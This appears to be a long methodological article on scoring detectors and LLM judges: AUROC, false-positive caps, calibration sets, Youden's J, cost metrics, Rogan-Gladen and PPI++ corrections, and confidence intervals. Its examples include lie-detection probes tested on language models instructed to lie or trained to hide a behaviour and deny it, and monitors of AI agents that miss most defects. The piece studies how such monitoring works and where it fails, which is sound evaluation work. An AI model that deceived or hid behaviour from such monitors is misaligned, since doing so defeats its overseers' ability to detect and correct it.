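A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most positives at a low FPR. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 7 of 37 positives at an FPR of 1%. An AUROC of 0.979 means that, on average, 2.1% of the negatives outscore a positive, which is more than the 1% that the FPR limit allows.

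The last row shows what random flagging would score. As in AuditBench, the units differ, because Zhang and colleagues measured the FPR per turn but the TPR per run. At the benchmark's average of 16 turns per run, randomly flagging 1% of turns would flag about 15% of runs (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The chance value is therefore closer to 0.15 than to 0.01, and catching 7 of 37 positives isn't clearly better than guessing. If the probe's false alarms cluster in a few runs, a smaller share of honest runs would have one, and the result would be more impressive. Catching all 37 at a 5% FPR is clearly better than chance whether or not the false alarms cluster.

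### Caps on the false positive rate

A score of 0.8 may mean different things from different detectors, so comparing them at the same score isn't fair. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that whoever makes the rules, such as a university, should first set a limit on the FPR it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap. The evaluator then adjusts each detector's threshold until its FPR is within the cap and compares how much machine-written text the detectors still catch. A cap is more practical than an exact FPR because, when a detector gives many items the same score, its FPR may jump from 0.4% to 1.3% with no threshold that gives a value in between.

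One study tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source model based on RoBERTa on 1,992 passages, including news, reviews and résumés. Only Pangram could meet a 0.5% cap on the false positive rate without losing much of its ability to detect machine-written text. Second place depended on the metric, since GPTZero had a lower false positive rate than OriginalityAI but also a lower AUROC.

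The cap of 0.5% allows at most nine false alarms in a corpus of this size. Jabarian and Imas also adjusted the thresholds on the same sample they used to compare the detectors, so the results don't guarantee that any detector would stay under 0.5% on new passages.

### Set the threshold on separate negatives

To find out how a detector would perform in use, an evaluator should set the threshold before looking at the test items, using a separate calibration set of negatives that resemble those the detector will process. With 500 negatives and a target FPR of 1%, at most five may score above the threshold, so the evaluator sets it at the sixth-highest score and flags only items that score higher. The evaluator then applies this threshold to the test set and reports the resulting TPR and FPR.

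Many papers skip this step and read the TPR at an FPR of 1% off the test set's own ROC curve, as Liang and Li did when comparing Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. This fairly describes how well detectors rank items, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found the right threshold in advance.

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, tested whether detectors work better on partly human text with clipping, which limits how much any single word can lower the score. In each of nine settings, they split the texts into 500 groups for tuning, 500 for calibration and 2,000 for testing, and kept each human text in the same group as its machine-written counterparts. With a target FPR of 5%, the detector Binoculars had an average FPR of 4.48% on the test texts without clipping and 4.82% with it.

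This makes their main result easier to trust. When human passages replaced a random 20% of the machine text, clipping raised the TPR of Binoculars from 58.8% to 85.7%. Since the FPR differed by only a third of a percentage point, the improvement can't come from flagging more human and machine text alike. These figures are averages, so the FPR could still differ more in some of the nine settings.

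Evaluators can also use the calibration set to find the threshold with the largest J, if it includes positives. Liang and Li compared this with a target FPR of 1% for their own detector of machine-written text, setting each threshold once on a mixture of texts and testing it on four sources:

| Source of machine text | FPR, 1% target | TPR, 1% target | J, 1% target | FPR, largest J | TPR, largest J | J, largest J |
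|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 100.0% | 0.991 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Llama 2 | 0.8% | 99.9% | 0.991 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.995 |
| Google PaLM | 0.8% | 92.1% | 0.913 | 0.2% | 85.7% | 0.855 |
| Claude Instant | 1.3% | 99.9% | 0.986 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.996 |

The threshold with the largest J on the calibration set was stricter than necessary. On PaLM text, it missed 14.3% of the machine-written texts instead of 7.9%. Its average J was also lower, at 0.960 against 0.970 for the 1% target. When a detector is nearly perfect, many thresholds have almost the same J, so chance variation in the calibration set determines which one has the largest.

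With a weaker detector, the threshold that maximizes J is usually far too lenient for anyone who wants few false alarms. Lowering the threshold increases J as long as TPR rises faster than FPR. If the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width and AUROC is 0.75, J peaks when the detector flags 32% of the negatives.

### How many calibration negatives a guarantee requires

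If 1% of the calibration negatives score above a threshold, its true FPR may still be well above 1%, because the calibration set is only a sample. With 500 negatives and the sixth-highest score as the threshold, so that five negatives exceed it, the true FPR will be between about 0.4% and 2.3% in 95% of cases.

To be more certain of staying under a cap, the evaluator can use the highest calibration score as the threshold. Let c be the score that exactly 1% of all negatives exceed. The threshold's true FPR is above 1% only if the threshold is below c, which happens only if every calibration negative scored below c. Each one does so with probability 0.99. If there are n of them and they are independent, the chance that all do is 0.99ⁿ. We want this chance to be at most 5%:

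0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The evaluator therefore needs at least 299 negatives to be 95% sure that the true FPR is at most 1%. The same calculation for other caps gives:

| Cap on the FPR | Calibration negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of negatives needed is 3 divided by the cap. The threshold that gives this guarantee will usually be stricter than necessary. With 299 negatives, its true FPR averages 1/300, or 0.33%, so the detector will miss some positives that it could have caught within the cap. More negatives allow a less strict threshold. With 473, the second-highest negative score is enough for the same guarantee, and with 628, the third-highest is enough.

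Liang and Li prove a more general bound. With probability 1 − δ, the true FPR differs from the target by at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) + 1/n, where n is the number of negatives. This holds for any target but is too loose to be useful for low ones. With 500 negatives and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6.3 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take almost 19,000 negatives.

Both results assume that the negatives are independent and come from the same population as the negatives the detector will be used on. Three hundred paragraphs from ten authors are not 300 independent texts, because an author whose style triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more.

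### Problems with a fixed false positive rate

The choice of FPR is partly arbitrary, but it can greatly change how good a detector looks. In *AgentDecept*, the TPR of the probe for false claims rose from 19% to 57% when the allowed FPR rose from 1% to 2%. When two detectors' ROC curves cross, the choice can also change which detector ranks higher. An evaluator should fix the main FPR before seeing the results, based on the consequences of a false alarm, and publish the curve or at least a few other points. For detectors of misaligned behaviour, reporting TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5% would be reasonable and would let later researchers compare their detectors with earlier ones.

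When the fixed FPR is low, the result depends on very few negatives. VendorBench-100 has only 21 real images, so one false alarm gives an FPR of 4.8%, and performance at 1% can't be measured. Liang and Li report TPR at an FPR of 0.01% from test sets with 1,000 human texts, where one false alarm is already 0.1%. They interpolated linearly between neighbouring points on the curve, so the highest-scoring human text strongly affects the reported values. In a check on 21,686 human texts, they found that interpolation changed TPR by at most 0.09 percentage points, but even in that larger set, an FPR of 0.01% corresponds to about two texts.

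*LeakBoost* also reports the partial area under the ROC curve at low FPRs, and argues that this is more stable than TPR at a single FPR. Dividing the partial area by the width of the FPR range gives the average TPR over that range. For FPRs between 0 and 1%, this average is 0.602 for detector P, 0.0125 for detector N and 0.005 for random scores. The average is less sensitive to the exact FPR chosen, but it still depends on the few highest-scoring negatives.

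Thresholds also may not carry over to new data. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of three lie detectors so that each flagged 1% of a language model's answers to ordinary requests. They then tested the detectors on models that they had instructed to lie, and on models that they had trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. The probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues appears here under the name Apollo. Did-You-Lie is a probe that reads the activations when the model answers a question about whether it lied, and the third detector uses the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. The values of J follow from the published medians for balanced accuracy:

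| Detector | AUROC, instructed to lie | J, instructed to lie | AUROC, trained to lie | J, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

On the trained models, Apollo's AUROC was still well above chance, but its J was almost 0. The threshold could have been in the wrong place for these models, or it could have worked as intended with a detector that was too weak for such a strict FPR limit. For example, if the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only about 8% of positives at a true FPR of 1%, for a J of about 0.07. We'd need the FPR on the new data to tell which explanation is right. If it is still near 1%, the threshold still works as intended and the detector is too weak.

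Did-You-Lie has the same AUROC as Apollo on these models but a much higher J. Either its ROC curve rises faster at low FPRs or its threshold is more lenient. The labels are also uncertain, because Cooney and colleagues could only infer from a model's written reasoning whether it believed it was lying.

### What each metric is good for

AUROC uses more of a small test set than TPR at a fixed FPR does. With 37 positives and 295 negatives, as in *AgentDecept*, AUROC uses all 10,915 positive-negative pairs, whereas TPR at an FPR of 1% depends on a threshold set by about three of the highest-scoring negatives. This makes AUROC a good choice early in development, for checking whether the scores contain any information. It also reveals when a detector ranks items backwards, as DeCLIP does in the first section.

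The largest J can be used to compare a detector that outputs scores with one that outputs only yes or no, because both results are then on the same scale. The gap between the largest J and J at the current threshold also shows how much a better threshold could help. If the gap is large, changing the threshold may be enough, but if it is small, only a better detector will raise J much.

TPR at a fixed FPR is most informative when false alarms are the main constraint, such as when a flag leads to an accusation or positives are rare. For a detector that people will use, the most relevant version is the TPR at a threshold set in advance on separate negatives, reported with the test-set FPR at that threshold.

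## Matching the metric to what the flags are used for

People use a detector's flags in two main ways. Some act on each flag, for example by investigating an author, so they need to know how many flags will be right and what consequences the errors will have. Others count flags to estimate how often a model misbehaves, and they can tolerate many wrong flags as long as they know the detector's error rates. J appears in the formulas for both uses, but both usually require other numbers too.

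### Precision at realistic base rates

A detector's precision in use can be very different from its precision on a test set, but we can calculate it at any base rate p from TPR and FPR. True flags make up a share p × TPR of all items and false flags a share (1 − p) × FPR, so

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, apply this arithmetic to academic publishing. A venue receives 20,000 submissions and uses a detector to find authors who broke its rules on AI. The detector has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.01, which they describe as strong by current standards. They work through violation rates of 5% and 1%, and the last row below extends the calculation to 0.5%:

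| Violation rate | Violators | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 800 | 190 | 81% |
| 1% | 200 | 160 | 198 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 80 | 199 | 29% |

J is 0.79 in every row. The number of false flags hardly changes, because nearly all authors comply in each case, but the number of true flags falls in proportion to the number of violations. With these error rates, true flags outnumber false ones only if more than about 1.2% of authors break the rules.

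A looser threshold makes this worse. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia calculate that at a 1% violation rate, raising the FPR to 5% would put 990 compliant authors under suspicion. They keep the TPR at 0.80, although a looser threshold would normally catch more violators. Even if it caught all 200, precision would be only 17%.

High precision at a low base rate requires an extremely low FPR. For 90% of flags to be correct at a violation rate of 0.5%, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.045% at the same TPR. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, guaranteeing an FPR that low would take about 6,700 calibration negatives.

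The FPR also has to reflect all compliant authors, including those who used AI in ways the venue allows. Suppose the venue lets authors polish their English with AI, a tenth of compliant authors did so, and the detector flagged half of them. At a 5% violation rate, false flags would rise from 190 to 1,121 and outnumber the 800 true ones.

A second check can help because the precision of the first stage becomes the base rate of the second. At a violation rate of 0.5%, the detector passes on 80 violators and 199 compliant authors. If a reviewer confirms 90% of the violators and wrongly confirms 5% of the others, 72 true and about 10 false cases remain, for a precision of 88%. This only works if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. A reviewer who finds the same formal writing style suspicious will confirm many of the detector's false alarms.

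### The cost of misses and false alarms

Precision ignores misses, so a detector that flags one obvious case and nothing else has a precision of 1. To weigh both errors, let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per item is

cost = M × p × (1 − TPR) + F × (1 − p) × FPR

Flagging nothing costs M × p, and flagging everything costs F × (1 − p). These two policies need no detector, so a natural yardstick is whichever is cheaper:

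normalised cost = cost / min(M × p, F × (1 − p))

A perfect detector scores 0. A score above 1 means that a team would do better to ignore the detector and follow the cheaper trivial policy. When flagging nothing is cheaper, the formula becomes

normalised cost = (1 − TPR) + β × FPR, where β = F × (1 − p) / (M × p)

Here β is the cost of flagging everything divided by the cost of flagging nothing. If the two costs are equal, β is 1 and the normalised cost is 1 − TPR + FPR, which equals 1 − J. Otherwise one error rate gets extra weight, and the normalised cost equals 1 − J only when that rate is zero.

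The two policies are equally bad when M / F = (1 − p) / p. At a base rate of 2%, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for invented citations, a miss would have to be 49 times as bad as a false alarm. At 25% it would have to be three times as bad, and at 50% equally bad.

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* uses this result to correct the common belief that J treats the two errors as equally undesirable. Youden wrote this himself, and added that his index doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups with and without the disease. If we count the harm per misclassified person, J weights the two errors equally only when those groups are the same size. An oncologist who used J to set thresholds for lung cancer would implicitly treat a missed case as worse in women than in men, because the disease is rarer in women.

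J's implied weighting of misses and false alarms is sometimes reasonable. In screening for a rare disease, a false alarm may only lead to a doctor's appointment, while a miss may lead to a death. The note therefore warns only against using J by default. It adds that decision-makers don't need exact weights, since a rough idea of which error matters more is enough to help.

### Detection cost and net benefit

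Two established metrics compare a system with the trivial policies. In speaker recognition, a system decides whether a particular person is in a recording. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, scores these systems by normalised cost, with the better of always accepting and always rejecting as the baseline. NIST weights both errors equally and averages the scores for two base rates, 1% and 0.5%, for which β is 99 and 199.

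These weights penalise false positives heavily. A system that caught every target with an FPR of 1% would have a J of 0.99, but its normalised cost would be 0.99 at the first base rate, which is barely better than always answering no, and 1.99 at the second, which is about twice as bad as always answering no.

NIST also reports the lowest cost that any threshold could have achieved. As with the largest J in the previous section, the gap between this and the actual cost shows how much a better threshold could lower the cost.

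Net benefit comes from medicine. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, called the threshold probability, t. *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains how t reflects costs. Treatment is worthwhile if the expected gain from treating an ill person exceeds the expected loss from treating a healthy one, so t / (1 − t) is the loss divided by the gain. For a detector this is F / M, and

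net benefit = p × TPR − (1 − p) × FPR × t / (1 − t)

Someone who would investigate any item with at least a 1 in 11 chance of being positive has a t of 1/11, and so treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of 0, and the evaluator also calculates the net benefit of flagging everything. At a given base rate and cost ratio, net benefit ranks detectors in the same order as normalised cost.

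Vickers and Elkin calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds, which is useful when people disagree about how much each kind of error matters. A later paper, also called *Decision curve analysis*, describes two models that predict prostate cancer. One had a higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61), but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from those facts alone which model would lead to better decisions, but can find out by comparing the models' net benefits at the thresholds patients might choose.

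### When J picks the wrong detector

Suppose the venue with 20,000 submissions has a violation rate of 1% and three detectors to choose from. The middle one has the error rates from the earlier example, and the other two are invented. The last three columns give the normalised cost if a miss costs as much as 1, 10 or 99 false alarms:

| Detector | TPR | FPR | J | Miss = 1 | Miss = 10 | Miss = 99 |
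|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 5.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

J is always highest for the lenient detector. But if a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation, using that detector does five times as much harm as having no detector. It catches 190 violators and accuses 990 compliant authors, for a total net benefit of 190 − 990 = −800. The middle detector also does more harm than good, with a net benefit of 160 − 198 = −38. Only the strict detector is worth using, because it catches 100 violators and wrongly accuses about 20 authors.

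The venue can choose a detector from a rough estimate of how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The strict detector is best if that number is below about 3, the middle one if it is between 3 and 26, and the lenient one if it is above 26. A committee that can only agree on "somewhere between 5 and 20" can therefore choose the middle detector.

The harm a false alarm does depends largely on what happens after the flag. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose a series of responses, from a request for clarification to an integrity review and finally a sanction, each requiring stronger evidence than the last. A venue could reasonably use the lenient detector to decide whom to ask for clarification, and require much stronger evidence before opening an investigation.

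### Counting how often models misbehave

All of these calculations need a base rate, which someone may have to estimate by running a detector on a sample and counting its flags. AI developers similarly use a judge to measure how often their models break a rule.

Let x be the true rate of the behaviour and y the rate that the judge measures. The judge flags a share TPR of the responses that show the behaviour and a share FPR of the rest, so

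y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x

If two models' true rates differ by Δx, the FPR term cancels out and the measured difference is J × Δx. Collot and colleagues describe the judge as a linear filter that shrinks every true difference by the factor J. For example, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 has a J of 0.7. It reports 27% for a model that misbehaves 10% of the time and 34% for one that misbehaves 20% of the time. The measured difference is 7 points instead of 10, and the second model's measured rate is about 1.3 times the first's, although its true rate is twice as high.

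Two thirds of this judge's flags on the first model are wrong, so a single flag isn't enough evidence to punish anyone. But the judge can still be useful for counting cases, because we can correct the count for predictable errors.

For rare behaviours, false positives cause almost all of the error in the measured rate. If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of its responses and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 1%, the measured rate is 1.09%, nearly 11 times too high. Reducing the TPR to 0.5 would only lower this to 1.05%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about language models that label rule-breaking content. The bias from false positives, relative to the true rate, is roughly the FPR divided by the true rate, so it grows quickly as violations become rarer.

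### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving y = FPR + J × x for x gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

estimated true rate = (y − FPR) / J

For the two models above, the formula gives (0.27 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 10% and (0.34 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 20%. The evaluator estimates TPR and FPR by having people label some of the responses the judge labelled.

The correction removes the bias but adds noise. Dividing by J also divides any chance error in the measured rate by J, so if J is 0.5, an error of 1 point becomes 2 points. Variance is based on squared errors, so it grows as 1/J². If J is halved, the evaluator needs four times as many responses for the same precision, other things being equal. When J is 0, the measured rate is the same whatever the model does, and no correction can recover the true rate.

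Uncertainty about the judge's own error rates adds more noise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the total variance:

variance = [y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + x² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of negatives and positives that people label. When the behaviour is rare, (1 − x)² is close to 1 and x² is tiny, so uncertainty about the FPR matters far more than uncertainty about the TPR.

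The error rates used to correct a judge's flag rate may come from little data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether 65,704 pairs of items by different reviewers were similar, and estimated its error rates from 164 labelled pairs. The judge flagged 61 of 70 similar pairs and 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it flagged 5% of a large group of pairs, correcting for these error rates would give a rate of 2.2%. With one more false positive among the 94, the corrected rate would be 0.9%.

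If the measured rate is below the FPR, the estimate is negative, and the researchers set it to zero. They resample both the papers and the error rates when they calculate uncertainty, which accounts for the small size of the calibration set. But the calibration set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the error rates apply to such pairs.

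Low recall can make the correction almost useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In the paper's example, a measured rate of 10% could mean a true rate from 29% to 56%. This range is rough because the researchers hadn't measured the FPR and had counted recall in different units from the measured rate. On another part of the data, the judge flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct.

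### When human labels alone are better

An evaluator who pays people to label responses could also skip the judge and calculate the rate from those labels. Suppose the true rate is 10%, the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, and people label 200 randomly chosen responses, of which 20 are positives. The table compares four estimates by their standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error:

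| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Corrected judge on 1,000 responses, if we knew its error rates exactly | 2.0 points |
| Corrected judge on 1,000 responses, with error rates from the 200 human labels | 4.4 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 2.1 points |
| PPI++, using the 200 human labels and the judge on 1,000 responses | 1.9 points |

The corrected judge's estimate is less than half as precise as one from the human labels we used to correct it. Running the judge on more responses would hardly help, because most of the noise comes from estimating its false positive rate on only 180 negatives.

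PPI++, a version of a method called prediction-powered inference, starts from the human-labelled rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate on the labelled set + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled set)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance. If the judge is poor, λ is close to 0 and the result is nearly what the human labels alone would give. Fiedler (2026) calls this graceful degradation in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and also reports that an earlier comparison, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

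Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than human labels alone, assuming an unlimited number of judge verdicts and a large random sample of human labels. The condition simplifies to MCC² > 1/2, so the judge's MCC against the human labels must be above 0.71 at the true base rate. In our example, it is 0.47. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

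A clear advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that the calibration set can have a different base rate from the responses being measured. The correction takes only TPR and FPR from the calibration set, and these may stay the same when the base rate changes. An evaluator can therefore add extra positives to the set, which helps when a random sample of 200 would probably contain none. Human labels alone and the standard form of PPI++ would both give biased estimates from a set with extra positives.

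### Does the highest J identify the best judge?

Because J determines how much of a true difference a judge preserves, Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, which is always the one with the highest J. They tested this in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose true rates of misbehaviour were between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then checked how often each metric, calculated on a separate labelled set, would have picked that judge:

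| Metric used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy did best, but the simulated judges aren't much like the ones a developer would consider. Collot and colleagues drew each TPR and FPR at random from between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance and tended to rank models in reverse order. In one scenario out of eight, all three judges were worse than chance. Much of balanced accuracy's advantage may come from avoiding these judges, which F1 often fails to do, rather than from choosing between two good ones.

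The sample sizes are also unclear. The main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same table.

We can test the recommendation directly by asking which judge is more likely to detect a real difference between two models. If each model gives n responses and both measured rates are close to y, the measured difference divided by its standard error is about

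J × Δx / √(2y(1 − y)/n)

For a given Δx and n, statistical power therefore depends on J / √(y(1 − y)), not on J alone. A judge that flags few responses has less random variation in its counts, which can make up for a lower J.

Collot and colleagues' own second example illustrates this. At a true rate of 20%, they prefer judge A because of its higher J:

| Judge | TPR | FPR | J | Measured rate y | J / √(y(1 − y)) |
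|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 7% | 0.88 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | 4% | 1.02 |

Judge B is better at detecting differences between models around this rate, and judge A would need about a third more responses to match it. Suppose one model misbehaves 15% of the time and another 25%, and each judge sees 1,000 responses from each model. The difference would be statistically significant about 63% of the time with judge B and about 51% with judge A. Judge B has more power at any true rate below about 62%, which includes the whole range in the simulation.

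In their first example, where the true rate is 8.3%, the judge with the higher J does only slightly better, at 1.55 against 1.53. Their J values, 0.61 and 0.49, make the gap look much larger than it is for this purpose.

Multiplying J / √(y(1 − y)) by √(x(1 − x)) gives MCC, so at a given true rate, the judge with the highest MCC has the most power to detect a small difference. MCC's dependence on the base rate, which Collot and colleagues object to, is appropriate here because power depends on the base rate too. But we should calculate MCC from TPR and FPR, using the true rate we expect the models to have.

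J is still the right metric for how much a judge shrinks a difference. A high J also offers some protection against errors that don't average out with more data. If the judge's FPR is slightly higher for one model than for another, this creates a false difference that stays the same however many responses we collect. The lower J is, the larger this false difference is relative to the true signal.

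### The judge may make different errors on different models

The result Δy = J × Δx assumes that the judge has the same TPR and FPR for every model. Collot and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and note that judges may favour their own responses or those of related models.

Even a modest difference in a judge's FPR between two models can make a comparison of them misleading. Suppose both models misbehave 10% of the time and the judge's TPR is 0.9 for both, but its FPR is 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The judge would flag the first model 27% of the time and the second 36%. Correcting both rates with the judge's error rates for the first model would increase the false difference from 9 percentage points to 13.

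Applying the same correction to both models can't change which one scores higher, because it subtracts the same FPR from each score and divides by the same positive J. It only makes the measured difference larger, whether or not that difference is real.

Fiedler found this problem in practice. He had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Here the positives are correct answers, so the rate being measured is accuracy. With Mistral Large as the judge, J on the biology questions was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's:

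| Estimate, judge Mistral Large | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.046 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.089 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.037 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +0.149 | −0.009 |

Gemma was slightly more accurate in biology, but the raw verdicts put it well behind (−0.127) and the shared correction put it even further behind (−0.330), which is about the raw difference divided by Qwen's J of 0.38. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of this bias, but Gemma's J was so close to 0 that the estimate was too uncertain to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but made the difference about three times too large.

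In mathematics, the judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's, a difference that could have been chance. The shared correction still made a near-tie look like a clear win for Qwen. Finding no significant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates, especially when two models are close. J can also be the same for both models when TPR and FPR both differ, so evaluators should compare those rates too.

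Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to use the same rates for all of them. This requires some of the labelling that shared rates were meant to avoid, but without it an evaluator can't tell whether an apparent difference between models is real or comes from the judge's error rates differing between them.

Error rates can also vary within one model's responses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that if high-risk content is harder to label, error rates from a convenient validation set will be wrong for the content that matters most. The calibration set should therefore contain the same kinds of positives and negatives as the responses the judge will count, even if it has more positives overall.

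### A short guide from use to metric

| Use of the flags | Main metric | What else to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Act on each flag, with a rough idea of what errors cost | Normalised cost or net benefit | Base rate in use, and a range of cost ratios |
| Accuse someone, with a fixed limit on false alarms | TPR at the capped FPR | Precision at several plausible base rates |
| Estimate how often one model misbehaves | Corrected rate, by PPI++ if the human labels are a random sample or Rogan-Gladen if they are not | The judge's TPR and FPR, and whether human labels alone would be more precise |
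| Choose a judge for comparing models | MCC at the rate of misbehaviour expected in those models | TPR and FPR for each model |
| Compare detectors before anyone knows how they will be used | J | TPR and FPR, so that others can calculate the metrics above |

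## Putting a confidence interval on one detector's score

We calculate all of these metrics from a limited number of items, so a new test set of the same size would give a somewhat different score. A confidence interval shows how large this chance variation is likely to be. If we repeated a test many times with fresh items from the same population and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the detector's true score. The percentage that actually contain it is the method's coverage, which is well below 95% for some popular methods.

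An interval only accounts for luck in which items ended up in the test, not for how the score would change with a different kind of item. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI ran three commercial detectors of AI-written text on 495 human passages and on passages by three language models. When the models wrote from a short prompt, one detector, Pangram, caught all 297 of their passages, which gives a 95% interval for its miss rate of 0 to 1.2%. But when Epoch showed the models five passages by a human author and asked for a new piece in the same style, Pangram missed 30 of 297, or 10.1%, well above the interval for short prompts.

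Other choices matter as much as the prompt. Pangram sometimes returns a verdict of "Mixed", which Epoch counted as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower the miss rate on imitated text from 10.1% to 6.1%, a change larger than the estimate's sampling error of 3.4 points either way. All the passages were about 500 words long, and Chicago Booth reports that the same three products lost accuracy on passages under 50 words. Wrong labels can also distort the score. If two of the 495 "human" passages had been machine-written and a flawless detector had flagged them, its measured FPR would have been 0.4%. Epoch guarded against this by using only text from before ChatGPT. A larger test set narrows the interval but doesn't reduce any of these errors.

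### The normal interval fails near 0 and 1

The textbook interval for a rate assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve. If a detector flags k of n negatives, the estimated FPR is f = k/n, and the interval is

f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n)

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch's 495 human passages, so the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0 for their false alarm rates, as if the test had proved that they never make a false alarm.

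The problem can remain even when there is a false alarm. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate of 0.5%, the normal interval's coverage is 94.5% with 591 items but 79.2% with 592. About 5% of samples this size contain no false alarms, so their intervals have zero width and miss the true rate. Another 15% contain exactly one false alarm. The upper limit for one false alarm falls from 0.5006% with 591 items to 0.4997% with 592, so those intervals no longer include the true rate.

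Brown and colleagues show that the normal interval can be unreliable even when it meets the condition textbooks often give, that the expected numbers of flagged and unflagged items are both at least 5 or 10. With 40 items and a true rate of 50%, both numbers are 20, but the coverage of the 95% interval is only 91.9%.

Two better methods are easy to calculate:

- **The Wilson interval** contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. The normal interval calculates the standard error from the observed rate, but Wilson's method calculates it separately for each possible true rate. With z = 1.96, the limits are (k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).
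- **The exact interval**, also called Clopper-Pearson, excludes a true rate if a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. When k is 0, the upper limit solves (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.025, so it is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

This is what the three methods give for some of Epoch's results:

| Result | Rate | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram or GPTZero, human text flagged | 0 of 495 (0%) | 0 to 0% | 0 to 0.77% | 0 to 0.74% |
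| OriginalityAI, human text flagged | 19 of 495 (3.8%) | 2.1% to 5.5% | 2.5% to 5.9% | 2.3% to 5.9% |
| Pangram, imitated scientific text by Gemini missed | 16 of 33 (48%) | 31% to 66% | 32% to 65% | 31% to 66% |

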